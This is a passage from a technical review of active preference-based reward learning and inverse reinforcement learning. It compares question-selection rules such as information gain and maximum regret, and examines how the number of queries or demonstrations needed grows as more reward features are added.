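The method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, consider its main practical problem. Their own method lets the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two weight vectors behave. For instance, f can measure whether they predict the same answers or rank trajectories in the same order. The best question is the one after which two random draws from the posterior are expected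 to be most similar. The score of a question Q is

Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where the sum is over the possible answers q and the averages are over the current posterior. The same posterior samples therefore serve for every candidate question. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w.

We can also use regret in this formula by letting f be minus the total regret that two candidates would cause each other. In the example, the average total regret between two random draws is 1.68. It should fall to 0.89 after "C or D?" but only to 1.08 after "A or D?". So the maximum-regret rule picks the worse question here, even when we judge questions by how much they reduce regret. The rule is based on how much regret would result from mistaking one candidate for another, and doesn't account for how much the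 answer will change the posterior.

Ellis and colleagues tested their method in three settings where the learned reward had to work somewhere other than where the questions were asked:

- **Synthetic data:** 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting.
- **Assistive robot:** a robot feeding a patient, with questions about one model of arm and a reward meant for another.
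- **Reddit comments:** 11 features of writing quality, with questions about veterinary advice and a test on philosophy.

Their method beat information gain in all three. This is good evidence for considering where the learned reward will be used, but weaker evidence that the method helps when that setting is the same as the training setting. Matching f to the final measure was not always best. On the Reddit data, the version designed to predict answers ended up ahead even on the measure that the ranking version was designed for.

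*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. It chooses each pair for the information it should give about a treatment's effect in the target population, rather than about the weights in general.

It is unclear how much any of these methods loses by looking only one step ahead. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that choosing questions by information gain comes close to the best possible sequence. The proof relies on questions having diminishing returns. Ellis and colleagues write that no guarantee is known for information gain, and that common scores in active reward learning lack the version of diminishing returns needed when each question depends on earlier answers.

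### What changes as features are added

An ideal question has a feature difference ψ that is nearly perpendicular to the current estimate of w, so the answer is hard to predict, and that points in the direction where the posterior is widest. With more features there are more such directions to cover, and for many of them a real machine may be unable to produce a pair of trajectories with the required feature difference.

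A question about smoothness alone, for example, would need two drives that differ in smoothness and match on every other feature, but a jerkier drive will usually also differ in speed and lane position. Bıyık and Sadigh include one artificial test system in which, unlike in driving, the controls are themselves the features, so every combination of feature values is possible.

Sadigh and colleagues searched directly over the car's controls, which guarantees that every question is physically possible. But this search has many local optima. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that this is why it did poorly on a lunar lander and on a robot that tosses an object into baskets.

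Another option is to change the surroundings, since a drive that is impossible in one traffic situation may be possible in another. The original formula for volume removal already allows the starting state and the other car's movements to vary, although Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other car's movements to keep the scenes realistic. *CRED* (2026) generates trajectories from weights drawn from the posterior and optimises the environment along with them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) reports an earlier test with ten simulated people, in which the method's questions were more informative than the baselines' for the first ten rounds. The method reached the true reward within 15 rounds in both test domains. On street maps, behaviour improved only slightly, because about 90% of it was already right before the first question.

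Most experiments avoid the search by preparing a fixed pool of pairs and picking the best pair from it. Bıyık and colleagues used 500,000 random pairs. The table shows how well such a pool covers the possible directions, assuming the feature differences point in random directions. It gives the angle from the ideal direction within which we should expect to find about one pair. The last column is the squared cosine of that angle, which measures how informative the pair is about the intended direction compared with an ideal question of the same length and difficulty.

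| Weights | Angle to the closest pair | Information about the intended direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1° | 100% |
| 12 | 20° | 88% |
| 19 | 32° | 72% |
| 100 | 63° | 20% |

The pool would need about a billion pairs to get within 20° with 19 weights. The loss at 12 or 19 weights is still fairly mild, and the rest of the information is still useful if the posterior is also wide in other directions. Real pools are worse because correlated features make most pairs point in a few similar directions, and no selection rule can choose a pair in a direction that is missing from the pool.

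Wilde and colleagues' 19-weight task, in which a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 marked areas, is an extreme case. Their pool had between 5 and 32 paths, depending on the start and goal. The differences between five paths span at most four directions, so questions about them leave the weights undetermined along at least 15 directions, however many are asked. This matters only if the weights will be reused for choices beyond those five paths.

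*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) states that the usual approximation finds a nearly optimal question with high probability as the pool of questions and the number of posterior samples grow, but this result doesn't specify how large the pool must be for a given number of weights. Simplifying the posterior doesn't remove the need for a large enough pool. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tracks uncertainty in only a few directions of a large reward model, but still picks its questions from a fixed pool.

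### Different trajectories, similar rewards

Two trajectories can also differ on many features and still be about equally good, because the advantages of one cancel its disadvantages. A drive may be faster and smoother but come closer to another car and end in the wrong lane. If w has length 1 and ψ has length 2 and a random direction, the typical difference in reward is 2/√d, which is 1 for 4 weights and 0.2 for 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person would then pick the worse option 31% of the time with 4 weights, 39% with 12, 41% with 19 and 46% with 100.

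This calculation assumes that ψ keeps the same length as features are added. If its length grows with √d instead, the share of mistakes stays near 31%. In Wilde and colleagues' simulations, which include their own 12-feature extension of Driver, questions even became easier:

| Task | Weights | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 84% | 94% |
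| Extended Driver | 12 | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile robot | 19 | 99% | 99% |

The paper attributes the easier questions in the extended Driver to larger differences in reward between the sampled trajectories. So adding features can lead to near-ties but doesn't have to, and much depends on how the features are scaled. The people answering were also simulated, so reading all 12 or 19 features took them no effort.

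A poor starting point can also waste questions. When an algorithm starts from demonstrations, its posterior may put high confidence on wrong weights for features the person neglected while demonstrating, and the algorithm then has to use its early questions to correct them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first sort the features into those the person demonstrated well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. They keep what the demonstrations showed about the well-demonstrated features, discard it for the neglected ones, and assume the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours those about the neglected features.

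Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, and start those features with a strong prior against them. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The questions have to cover fewer weights, which should help more as feature lists grow. However, the method depends on the language model sorting features correctly, because a relevant feature that it wrongly dismisses also starts with a strong prior against it.

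### Asking in batches

Choosing questions one at a time can keep people waiting. In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, each question took 79 seconds to choose for Driver and 177 for the lunar lander. They cut the average to about 5.5 seconds for Driver and 4 for the lunar lander by choosing ten questions at a time and updating the posterior only after all ten answers. Part of the speedup came from using a prepared pool of questions, since the one-at-a-time method searched over the controls directly.

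The simplest batch consists of the ten questions with the highest scores, but these tend to be nearly the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh compared this with three ways of making the batch more varied, all starting from the 200 highest-scoring questions:

- **Medoids:** group the questions into ten clusters by their feature differences, and take the most central question from each.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, but only with questions on the outer boundary of the set.
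- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar questions, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten are left.

On the artificial system where every feature combination is possible, successive elimination did best of the four batch methods on average and the simple batch did worst. One-at-a-time selection needed fewer questions than any of them, because the tenth question in a batch is chosen before the first nine are answered. Larger batches needed more questions. The theoretical guarantee allows for up to ten times as many with batches of ten, but it assumes that nine of the ten questions provide no information, and the actual increase was much smaller. On the lunar lander and the tossing robot, batches did better than one-at-a-time selection, whose search was unreliable.

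Batches may be less wasteful when there are many weights. With 19 weights, ten questions can all point in perpendicular directions if the pool contains such questions, but with 4 weights some of them must overlap. Early answers change the posterior most, so Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later.

### Active selection against random questions

In simulated robotics, active selection usually works better than choosing questions at random or by other non-active means. Sadigh and colleagues found that driving preferences could be learned faster with it than without it. Bıyık and Sadigh's batch methods clearly outperformed random questions across five simulated tasks, because many of the random ones were redundant. These tasks had few features, and the simulated people mostly answered without error, which favours active selection.

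Active selection has shown less benefit for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. Other AI models acted as judges in place of people. Compared with random selection, active selection barely increased how often the judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each round took about 20 times as long.

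Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are informative enough because the models already contain so much knowledge and generate such varied responses. Their selection rule may also partly explain the result. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. A large estimated difference often means that the answer is easy to predict, so a rule that maximizes information gain would avoid such pairs unless the estimate was very uncertain. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this particular rule than against active selection in general.

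Active selection did help the fragile Gemma-2B model when the goal was harmlessness. With one of the judges, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points when pairs were chosen at random, though the drop varied widely because some runs collapsed. Accuracy stayed about the same with active selection.

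## What happened when features were added in driving and other simulations?

Most tests of preference learning keep the list of features fixed. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh tested five simulated machines with three to six features each, but the tasks and the features themselves also differed, so it is impossible to separate the effect of having more features from the effect of the task. An early experiment that added features to a single task came in 2020.

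### From 4 features to 12 and 19

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared information gain with their own maximum-regret rule, which asks about pairs of trajectories that would be costly to confuse. They used three tasks:

- **Driver:** the usual four features.
- **Extended Driver:** the same road with eight more features, which makes 12. The new ones are distance travelled, total sideways movement, total and maximum sideways acceleration, total and maximum angular acceleration, lowest speed, and smallest distance to the other car.
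- **Mobile:** the robot in a building with 18 marked areas. Each area has a feature for the length of the path inside it, and travel time is the nineteenth feature.

Simulated people answered ten questions per run, with 200 runs for each experiment. Each person had a random weight vector of length 1 and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Because the weights were random, some people had strange preferences. For example, a negative weight on heading rewards a car for not following the road.

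The paper reports the regret and the error in the weights. Regret here is the reward lost divided by the best possible reward or, for the mobile robot, the extra cost divided by the lowest possible cost.

| Task | Error in the weights | Regret with information gain | Regret with maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (4) | Smaller with information gain | Slightly lower in the last two questions | Lower between questions 2 and 8 |
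| Extended Driver (12) | Little progress with either rule | Median about 5% after ten questions, upper quartile up to 20% | Mean and median close to 0 by question 8 |
| Mobile (19) | Equally poor with both rules | Median 0 by question 8, but mean still about 15% | Close to 0 in nearly all runs after question 5 |

No selection rule could have estimated the weights well in the two larger tasks. With 4 weights, ten perfect answers can be enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.995. With 12 weights, ten perfect answers can fail to distinguish two directions whose cosine similarity is 0.86, and with 19 weights, two directions whose similarity is only 0.77.

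With maximum regret, the car in the extended task drove almost as well as possible by question 8, even though the learned weights were still far from the true ones. Information gain made little progress after question 6, and its questions became harder to answer from question 7 on. Wilde and colleagues suspect it was converging to a local optimum. They conclude that information gain performs worse as features are added, while maximum regret continues to perform well.

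### Was the number of features responsible?

In the driving tasks, the two rules used different pools of questions. The pool for information gain was 500,000 pairs of random trajectories. The pool for maximum regret was the 19,900 possible pairs of 200 trajectories, each the best for some random set of weights. The maximum regret pool may have contained better questions, because a trajectory that is best for some set of weights could plausibly be the best one for the user, while a random trajectory often couldn't.

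Wilde and colleagues checked this by giving information gain the optimal trajectories too, and report in a footnote that the driving results did not change. The footnote has no numbers, but it makes the pool an unlikely explanation for the gap in the extended task. Still, one of the two rules directly targets the quantity the paper uses to compare them.

The mobile robot results are weaker evidence. Information gain did very poorly there with random paths, so both rules used the same small pool of 5 to 32 paths. With five paths, one can find the best by comparing two, then comparing the winner with each remaining path in turn, which takes four comparisons and no knowledge of the weights. If 99% of answers are correct, this method finds the best path about 96% of the time. With 32 paths it would take 31 comparisons, so the features must have helped in the larger cases. But success after five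 questions probably depended heavily on the short list of paths, and a robot with 19 weights and thousands of possible paths could need far more questions.

Even the two driving tasks differ in more than the number of features. Questions were easier to answer in the extended version, which would have partly offset the added difficulty of learning more weights.

In 2021, Wilde and colleagues ran both rules again on the ten-feature version of Driver. According to Bıyık, the experiment used 71 random sets of true weights, each with four settings of the simulated person, for 284 runs per rule. The table shows the results after 20 questions in which the person could also call the two options about equal.

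| Selection rule | Cosine similarity | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 97% |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 97% |
| Random | 0.64 | 94% |

This time the two active rules produced equally good behaviour, but information gain estimated the weights clearly more accurately. The features, the number of questions and the form of the answers all differ from the 2020 experiment, so the tie does not refute the earlier result. It suggests, though, that information gain can handle ten features if it gets 20 questions. Reward with random questions was only three percentage points lower, which leaves little room for any selection rule to improve behaviour in this task.

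If the car always ends in exactly one lane, the three final-lane features leave one direction of w undetermined, which also keeps the cosine similarities below 1. A random vector of ten weights has on average a tenth of its squared length in that direction, so even a learner that estimated the rest of w perfectly would reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.95.

### A sweep from 4 to 32 weights

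*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of dimension, running the same artificial task with 4, 8, 16 and 32 weights. The options are points in the feature space, not movements of a real machine, so no physical limits restrict which features can go together. For each method and dimension, 100 simulated people ranked four options at a time, 30 times over. A simulated person chooses each of the four options as best with probability proportional to its exp(R), then chooses among the remaining three in the same way, and so on.

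The paper compares information gain with two methods built on CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm. CMA-ES draws options from a bell-shaped distribution over the feature space and, after each ranking, moves the distribution towards the options the person ranked highest. These options are often too similar to rank reliably. The paper's own method, CMA-ES-IG, therefore draws many options, groups them into four clusters and shows the person the centre of each. All three methods use Bayes' rule to turn the rankings into a posterior over the weights.

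The table gives the average cosine similarity over the 30 rankings. This average understates the final accuracy because it includes the early rankings, when little is known.

| Method | 4 weights | 8 weights | 16 weights | 32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Information gain did best with 4 and 8 weights, although its lead over plain CMA-ES was not significant, and worst with 16 and 32.

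A simple calculation shows how large a drop to expect. Suppose every ranking provides b bits of information, shared equally among the d weights. After t rankings, each weight has received bt/d bits. This narrows its uncertainty by a factor of 2^(bt/d) and reduces its variance by the square of that factor. If the weight vectors have length 1, the expected cosine similarity between the true weights and a random draw from the posterior is then

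1 − 2^(−2bt/d).

With b set to 1.35 bits, the formula matches information gain's average of 0.93 with 4 weights. (A ranking of four options has 24 possible orders, so it can provide at most 4.6 bits.) With the same b, the formula predicts averages of 0.86, 0.72 and 0.53 for 8, 16 and 32 weights, where the best method for each number of weights scored 0.85, 0.72 and 0.52.

The formula depends on t and d only through t/d, so doubling the number of weights doubles the number of rankings needed. Theory predicts this proportional growth when people make few mistakes, and also when answers are noisy but feature differences get longer as features are added. The steeper d² growth does not appear here, but it might with noisier answers on a fixed scale, or in a longer test aimed at high precision.

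The fit also shows that information gain fell short by 0.11 with 16 weights and 0.16 with 32. This is odd, because a rule that actually picked the most informative question should not do worse than one that ignores information. The likely cause is the search for the question or the approximation of the score. Dennler and colleagues note that algorithms like CMA-ES tend to do better in problems with roughly 10 to 500 dimensions, and Bayesian optimisation in those with fewer than ten.

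Another possible cause is that the 2026 paper computes the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer from the single most likely weight vector, while the standard formula averages over the posterior. With 32 weights and few rankings, the most likely vector can be far from the true one. However, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the standard formula and almost identical results for information gain. The two papers probably share these runs, so it is unclear which formula produced them, and the earlier paper is not independent confirmation.

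The three methods rank in the same order by regret as by cosine similarity at every dimension. With 4 weights, average regret was 0.12 for information gain and 0.27 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 weights, it was 2.12 and 1.45, respectively. Regret could never exceed 2 if the weights and the features both had a length of at most 1, so the features must be on a larger scale. That scale may change with the dimension, so we should not conclude that information gain did eighteen times worse with 32 weights than with 4.

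Choosing a question by information gain also became slower, taking 0.4 seconds with 4 weights and 6.3 seconds with 32. CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds even with 32.

The methods also differed in the quality of the options they showed. Information gain tends to select options that the current estimate rates as equally good. In this task, their average reward stayed near zero at 8, 16 and 32 weights, so a person would keep seeing mediocre options even as the estimate improved. In the 2024 version, the options from CMA-ES-IG had average rewards of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.53 at the same numbers of weights, so adding weights slowed the improvement a person would see but did not stop it.

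Dennler and colleagues also tested four more realistic tasks, including driving, but always with four features. For the robot voice, they compressed the 512 numbers describing each voice to four. Information gain's average cosine similarity was 0.95 for driving, 0.96 for designing a robot's face and 0.85 for choosing its voice. The 0.11 difference between the face and voice tasks, which have the same number of features, is larger than the 0.08 drop from going from 4 to 8 weights in the artificial task. Experiments that change both the task and the number of features therefore need cautious reading.

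### Walking robots with 2, 4 and 6 features

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk in a way that a simulated person preferred. The simulated person answers ten questions at a time, and DAPPER then trains a new policy (the program that controls the robot's movements) from scratch. Each question compares trajectories from two different policies. DAPPER favours pairs that a learned classifier predicts people can tell apart.

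The scaling test used three tasks:

- **Posture (2 features):** body height and body tilt.
- **Trot (4 features):** the length of the front left leg's step cycle, and the timing of the other three legs relative to it.
- **Normal walk (6 features):** all of the above.

The simulated person has a target for each feature and prefers the trajectory with the smaller distance

D = (|e₁| + … + |e_d|)/√d,

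where each e is the difference between a feature and its target, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two distances differ by less than 0.3, the person can't decide. A neural network learns the reward, so d is the number of features the person cares about, and the number of parameters to learn is much larger.

Over five runs per task, the number of questions needed tended to rise with the number of features. DAPPER learned faster than the earlier methods in all three tasks. The earlier methods performed worst with six features, because very few of their pairs contained options different enough for the person to choose between. DAPPER still needed hundreds of questions to learn a satisfactory gait, though this was about a tenth as many as previous approaches needed.

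Part of the increase may come from how the paper defines success. In its other tests, a gait counts as learned when D falls below 0.02. Because the formula divides by √d rather than d, the average error per feature must then be below 0.014 with two features, 0.010 with four and 0.008 with six. If the scaling test used the same threshold, the tasks with more features also had to meet a stricter standard. The posture and trot tasks also have no features in common, so the step from two features to four changed which features were used as well as how many.

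The threshold of 0.3 comes from an experiment in which five people judged 105 pairs of gaits that differed in height and tilt. When the distances were nearly equal, they could not decide in about 60% of cases, but when the distances differed by more than 0.4, they could always decide. Kadokawa and colleagues suggest that people may need larger differences when there are more features. If so, a threshold measured with two features makes the six-feature task look easier than it would be for real people.

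### Text summaries with 2, 3 and 4 attributes

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) ran similar tests for language models in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*. Their method, AMPLe, learns how much a reader cares about different qualities of a text. In the test with the most attributes, GPT-4 scored news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and a simulated reader compared pairs of summaries. The reader's four weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so the method has to learn only three of them.

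AMPLe chooses questions by volume removal and assumes, as Wilde and colleagues did in 2020, that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. With four attributes, it converged within 20 questions when the reader made no mistakes and within 40 when about 10% of answers were wrong.

To test the effect of adding attributes, the paper used true weights proportional to (1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3, 4), and measured the distance between the learned and true weights after 30 questions. This error grew with the number of attributes, but much less for AMPLe than for the three alternatives. The comparison is reasonably fair, because always guessing equal weights would give nearly the same error in each case (0.24, 0.24 and 0.22).

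Two of the three alternatives were at a disadvantage unrelated to the number of weights. They used the Bradley–Terry model but assumed a less consistent reader than the simulated one. Normally the learned weights could all scale up to fit very consistent answers, but they cannot when they must sum to 1. Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate can then converge to the wrong weights even with unlimited random questions.

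In the example, the true weights are (0.1, 0.9) and the reader never makes a mistake. In nearly every question, the summaries differ only on the first attribute, and the reader picks the better one. Each of these answers raises the estimated first weight, because a larger weight makes the answer more probable under the model. The answer to a rare question shows that the second attribute matters more than four times as much as the first, but the many easy answers outweigh it, and the estimate moves towards (1, 0). The large gap between AMPLe and these two alternatives at four attributes is therefore partly due to the wrong model of the reader.

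The test used only one set of true weights per dimension and five repeats. Elsewhere in the paper, AMPLe did well on a wide range of true weights, but those tests used three attributes.

### Longer lists of learned features

Adding hand-written features keeps the old ones and gives the learner more weights to estimate. When a neural network learns the features from data, a longer list may also be better. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) tested lists of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 learned features with real people.

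A small wheeled robot helps people find things in a room, and the behaviours were its signals, such as the sound it makes when it has found an item. In the first stage, 25 people browsed hundreds of possible signals and tried out the ones that looked interesting. A network then learned features that placed the signals a person had tried close together and far from those that person had ignored. In the second stage, 42 other people each ranked five signals ten times. Each ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, so each person provided 100.

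The paper compares seven ways of learning features, including variants and simpler alternatives. This table shows the average cosine similarity for the best of the seven at each list length.

| Signal | 8 features | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Sound | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Head movement | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

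Accuracy dropped steadily for sounds, rose for head movements, and peaked at 32 features for videos. Perhaps eight features were enough to describe the sounds but not the head movements, where the better description helped more than the additional weights hurt. Other explanations are possible because the best method changes from column to column and each person ranked only one kind of signal, which leaves about 14 people per row if the groups were equal.

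The cosine similarities are also hard to compare with those from simulations. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Dennler and colleagues used the features of each person's favourite behaviour instead. Those features would point in exactly the direction of the true weights w if the behaviours filled a sphere in feature space, but a finite set of videos or sounds doesn't. Even a perfect estimate of the weights could therefore score well below 1.

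### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Features | Questions | Measure | Result with more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues, driving | 4, 12 | 10 | Weight error and regret | Weights much harder to learn. Regret still near 0 with maximum regret, about 5% with information gain |
| Wilde and colleagues, mobile robot | 19 | 10 | Weight error and regret | Weights poor. Regret near 0 with maximum regret, but few paths to choose from |
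| Dennler and colleagues, artificial task | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 30 rankings of four | Average cosine similarity | Best method falls from 0.93 to 0.52 |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, walking robot | 2, 4, 6 | As many as needed | Questions until the gait is right | More questions |
| Oh and colleagues, text summaries | 2, 3, 4 | 30 | Distance from the true weights | Larger error, with the smallest increase for AMPLe |
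| Dennler and colleagues, robot signals | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 100, from ten rankings | Average cosine similarity to the favourite's features | Falls for sound, rises for head movement |

In the tests with simulated people, adding features made the weights harder to learn or required more questions. The table gives much less evidence about how fast the number of questions grows with the number of weights, d. Only the artificial task varies d and little else, and its four values fit growth proportional to d. Going from two features to four would double the number of questions if it grew in proportion to d, and quadruple it if it grew as d². The tests with the walking robot and the summaries had five runs per setting and also changed the targets or the true weights, so they can hardly distinguish d from d² growth. None of the tests with known weights used more than 32 features.

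The number of questions may not carry over to real people, because simulated people choose exactly as their model prescribes. With four features, simulated passengers in the 2020 experiment needed about ten questions to get good driving. When Bıyık and Sadigh tested the four-feature Driver with ten real people, the learned driving became safe and sensible after about 70 questions. Some of the difference arises because Bıyık and Sadigh chose the questions in batches with a different rule. These experiments provide no comparable figure for real people and a driving task with 10 or 12 features.

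## How does learning from demonstrations scale?

A demonstration gives a value for every feature at once, so two minutes of driving can show someone's usual speed, preferred lane and following distance. When the feature list is long, it takes far fewer demonstrations to make a machine perform as well as the person than to find the person's weights.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng aimed only to perform as well as the expert. Write μ(π) for the features that a policy π collects on average over a trajectory, with features t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the policy's expected reward is w·μ(π). If μ_E is the same average for the expert, the two rewards differ by

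|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose w has length at most 1. A policy whose average features are within ε of the expert's then earns a reward within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are. A car that copies a person's average speed, lane use and distances will satisfy that person, even if nobody knows how much each of these matters to them.

The algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each iteration, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it. When the largest margin falls to ε, some mixture of the policies matches the expert's features to within ε. To follow the mixture, the car picks one policy at random at the start of each trip.

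Let η be the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible total reward, and δ the accepted chance of failure. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after at most on the order of (d/η²)·log(d/η) iterations, and that

(2d/η²)·ln(2d/δ)

demonstrations are enough. The factor d appears because each of the d averages needs a precision of about ε/√d, as each axis did in Ge and colleagues' binary search.

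*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves a bound without this factor by assuming that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The error in the reward is then a weighted average of the errors in the features, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the precision needed for each feature doesn't depend on d. The bound still grows logarithmically with d, because with more features, at least one of the averages is more likely to be off by chance. If the algorithm makes no other approximations, the bound is (18/η²)·ln(2d/δ). The table shows both bounds for η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

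| Features | Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,100 | 9,100 |
| 19 | 25,000 | 12,000 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,100,000 | 19,000 |

Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the demonstrations also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the table compares the two proofs more than the two methods. The slow growth depends on the weights summing to 1. If each new feature matters as much as the old ones, the absolute loss grows with d, while the loss relative to the largest possible reward stays the same.

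In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. A few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert's performance, and it needed even fewer when the regions with any reward were specified in advance.

Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulation with 15 features, five for the car's lane or side of the road and ten for its distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly copied all five styles. Their bound would require about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features. However, the bound covers the worst case, whereas two minutes in traffic contain many similar encounters, and they judged the styles by eye.

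### Fewer iterations, and sometimes better than the expert

Syed and Schapire also reduced the number of iterations. They treat learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights under which the apprentice does worst relative to the expert. The opponent starts with equal weights and, after each round, shifts weight from features on which the latest policy does better than the expert to those on which it does worse. After on the order of ln(d)/η² rounds, a random choice among the policies so far does nearly as well as the expert under any weights the opponent could pick.

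Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies ln d by 3, but it multiplies d·ln d, the growth in Abbeel and Ng's bound, by 300. The difference matters because every round involves solving a full planning problem to find the best policy for a new set of weights.

To assume nonnegative weights, the designer must already know whether each feature is good or bad. The apprentice can use this knowledge to outperform a poor expert. In a driving simulation with three features (speed, collisions and leaving the road), one expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. The game-theoretic method's apprentice drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

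A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. This roughly doubles the list, but it increases the number of rounds only slightly when that number grows with ln d. However, if the designer does this for every feature, the apprentice loses its advantage and only imitates the expert.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the true weights. In Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driving style, the driver preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so the weights for the middle and left lanes barely differ. The learned policy still drove in a similar style to the driver.

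### The maximum-entropy model

Many policies can have the same average features. Suppose someone drives trajectory A from the hand-worked example half of the time and B the other half, so their average features are (3, 2.5). A car that alternates between C, the fastest trajectory, and D, the slowest, has the same average. Any reward that is linear in the features therefore gives both the same average reward, even though the car never drives either of the person's trajectories.

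Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories that has the greatest entropy among all those that match the features. It adds no preferences beyond what the match requires. This leads to the exponential model used earlier for demonstrations. For a trajectory τ,

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where the normalising sum Z(w) adds up exp(w·φ) over every possible trajectory. In the example, the method gives each of the four trajectories a probability of 25%, which corresponds to w = 0. It would conclude that the driver has no preference between speed and distance.

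Let φ̄ be the average features of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is

w·φ̄ − log Z(w),

and its gradient is

φ̄ − Σ P(τ)·φ(τ),

which is the demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. At the best weights the two are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

One person demonstrated D, which has features (1, 4). At the balanced weights (0.6, 0.8), the model's average features are (3.10, 2.45). The gradient is therefore (−2.10, 1.55), so the next step lowers the weight on speed and raises the weight on distance. With only this demonstration, the gradient never reaches zero, because only a distribution that always picks D averages (1, 4). The weights keep growing unless a penalty or a limit stops them.

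In the same model, recovering the weights is harder than coming close to the expert's reward. The Fisher information from one demonstration is the covariance matrix of the features over all trajectories, weighted by each trajectory's probability. For a person who is nearly indifferent between trajectories, this is only twice the average information from comparing two random trajectories. If the features vary independently and on the same scale, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total variance in the estimated weights grows in proportion to d, as it does for comparisons. The number needed to come close to the expert's reward grows only with log d.

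If every action in every state has its own reward, even unlimited demonstrations leave many reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well, which is the degeneracy Ng and Russell found. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that these reward functions can lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

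Economists who need the exact reward, for instance to predict how customers would react to a coupon, add an assumption that fixes the reward of a reference action. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, conclude that imitating behaviour is strictly easier than recovering the reward.

### Why the normalising sum is the bottleneck

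Computing the gradient requires the model's expected features, which are a sum over all trajectories. This sum changes whenever the weights do, so an algorithm must recompute it at every step. A Bayesian method must recompute it for every weight vector it samples.

On a road map, Ziebart and colleagues can sum over all routes without listing each one. For each road segment, they store the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination, which they calculate from the sums for the neighbouring segments. Twenty junctions in a row with two exits each allow more than a million routes, but this calculation has only 40 terms.

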